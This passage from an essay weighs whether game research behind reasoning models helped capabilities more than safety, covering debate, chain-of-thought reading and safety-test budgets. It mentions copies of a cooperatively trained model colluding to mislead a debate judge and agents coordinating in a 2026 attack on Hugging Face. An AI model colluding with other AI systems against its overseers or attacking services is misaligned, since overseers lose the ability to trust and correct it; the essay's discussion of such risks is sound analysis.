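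Debate also conflicts with how OpenAI trains agents to work together. It protects the judge only if each debater tries to expose the other, and copies of a model that had learned to cooperate might mislead the judge together. According to Xu, Brown suspects that highly cooperative training contributed to the coordination among the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026. He still defends such training, arguing that the alternative is to teach agents to deceive each other, and that a thousand agents with one shared aim present one alignment problem instead of a thousand. He acknowledged that people at OpenAI disagree about this.

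### Capabilities or safety

One reading of this history is that the transfer from game research mainly made AI more capable. Reasoning models raised the leading scores by almost nine months' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and other laboratories quickly followed. Some of the safety benefits only fix problems that test-time compute made worse. For example, a $10 million safety test was unnecessary when models gained almost nothing from extra spending. And o1 lacks Cicero's separate planner, the part that safety researchers liked most.

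The other reading compares reasoning models with what developers might have built instead. Without long reasoning, developers would have kept looking for ways to make models more capable, perhaps by building larger ones that answered without writing anything down. Reasoning models gave researchers something to read, at least for a few years, and researchers can spend heavily on one model to preview what later ones will do cheaply. Brown has also used his position to argue publicly that current safety tests are too small, a problem that someone without his experience of search might not have noticed so early.

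The evidence is stronger for gains in capabilities than for benefits to safety. Epoch AI has quantified those gains, but nobody has shown how many dangerous plans people caught by reading chains of thought, or how many laboratories raised their testing budgets because of Brown's argument. The safety benefits also depend on whether developers use a preview of future capabilities to prepare.

Either way, poker research deserves only a small share of the credit or blame. If reasoning models would have arrived about three months later without it, so would most of their risks and the chains of thought that help people see those risks.
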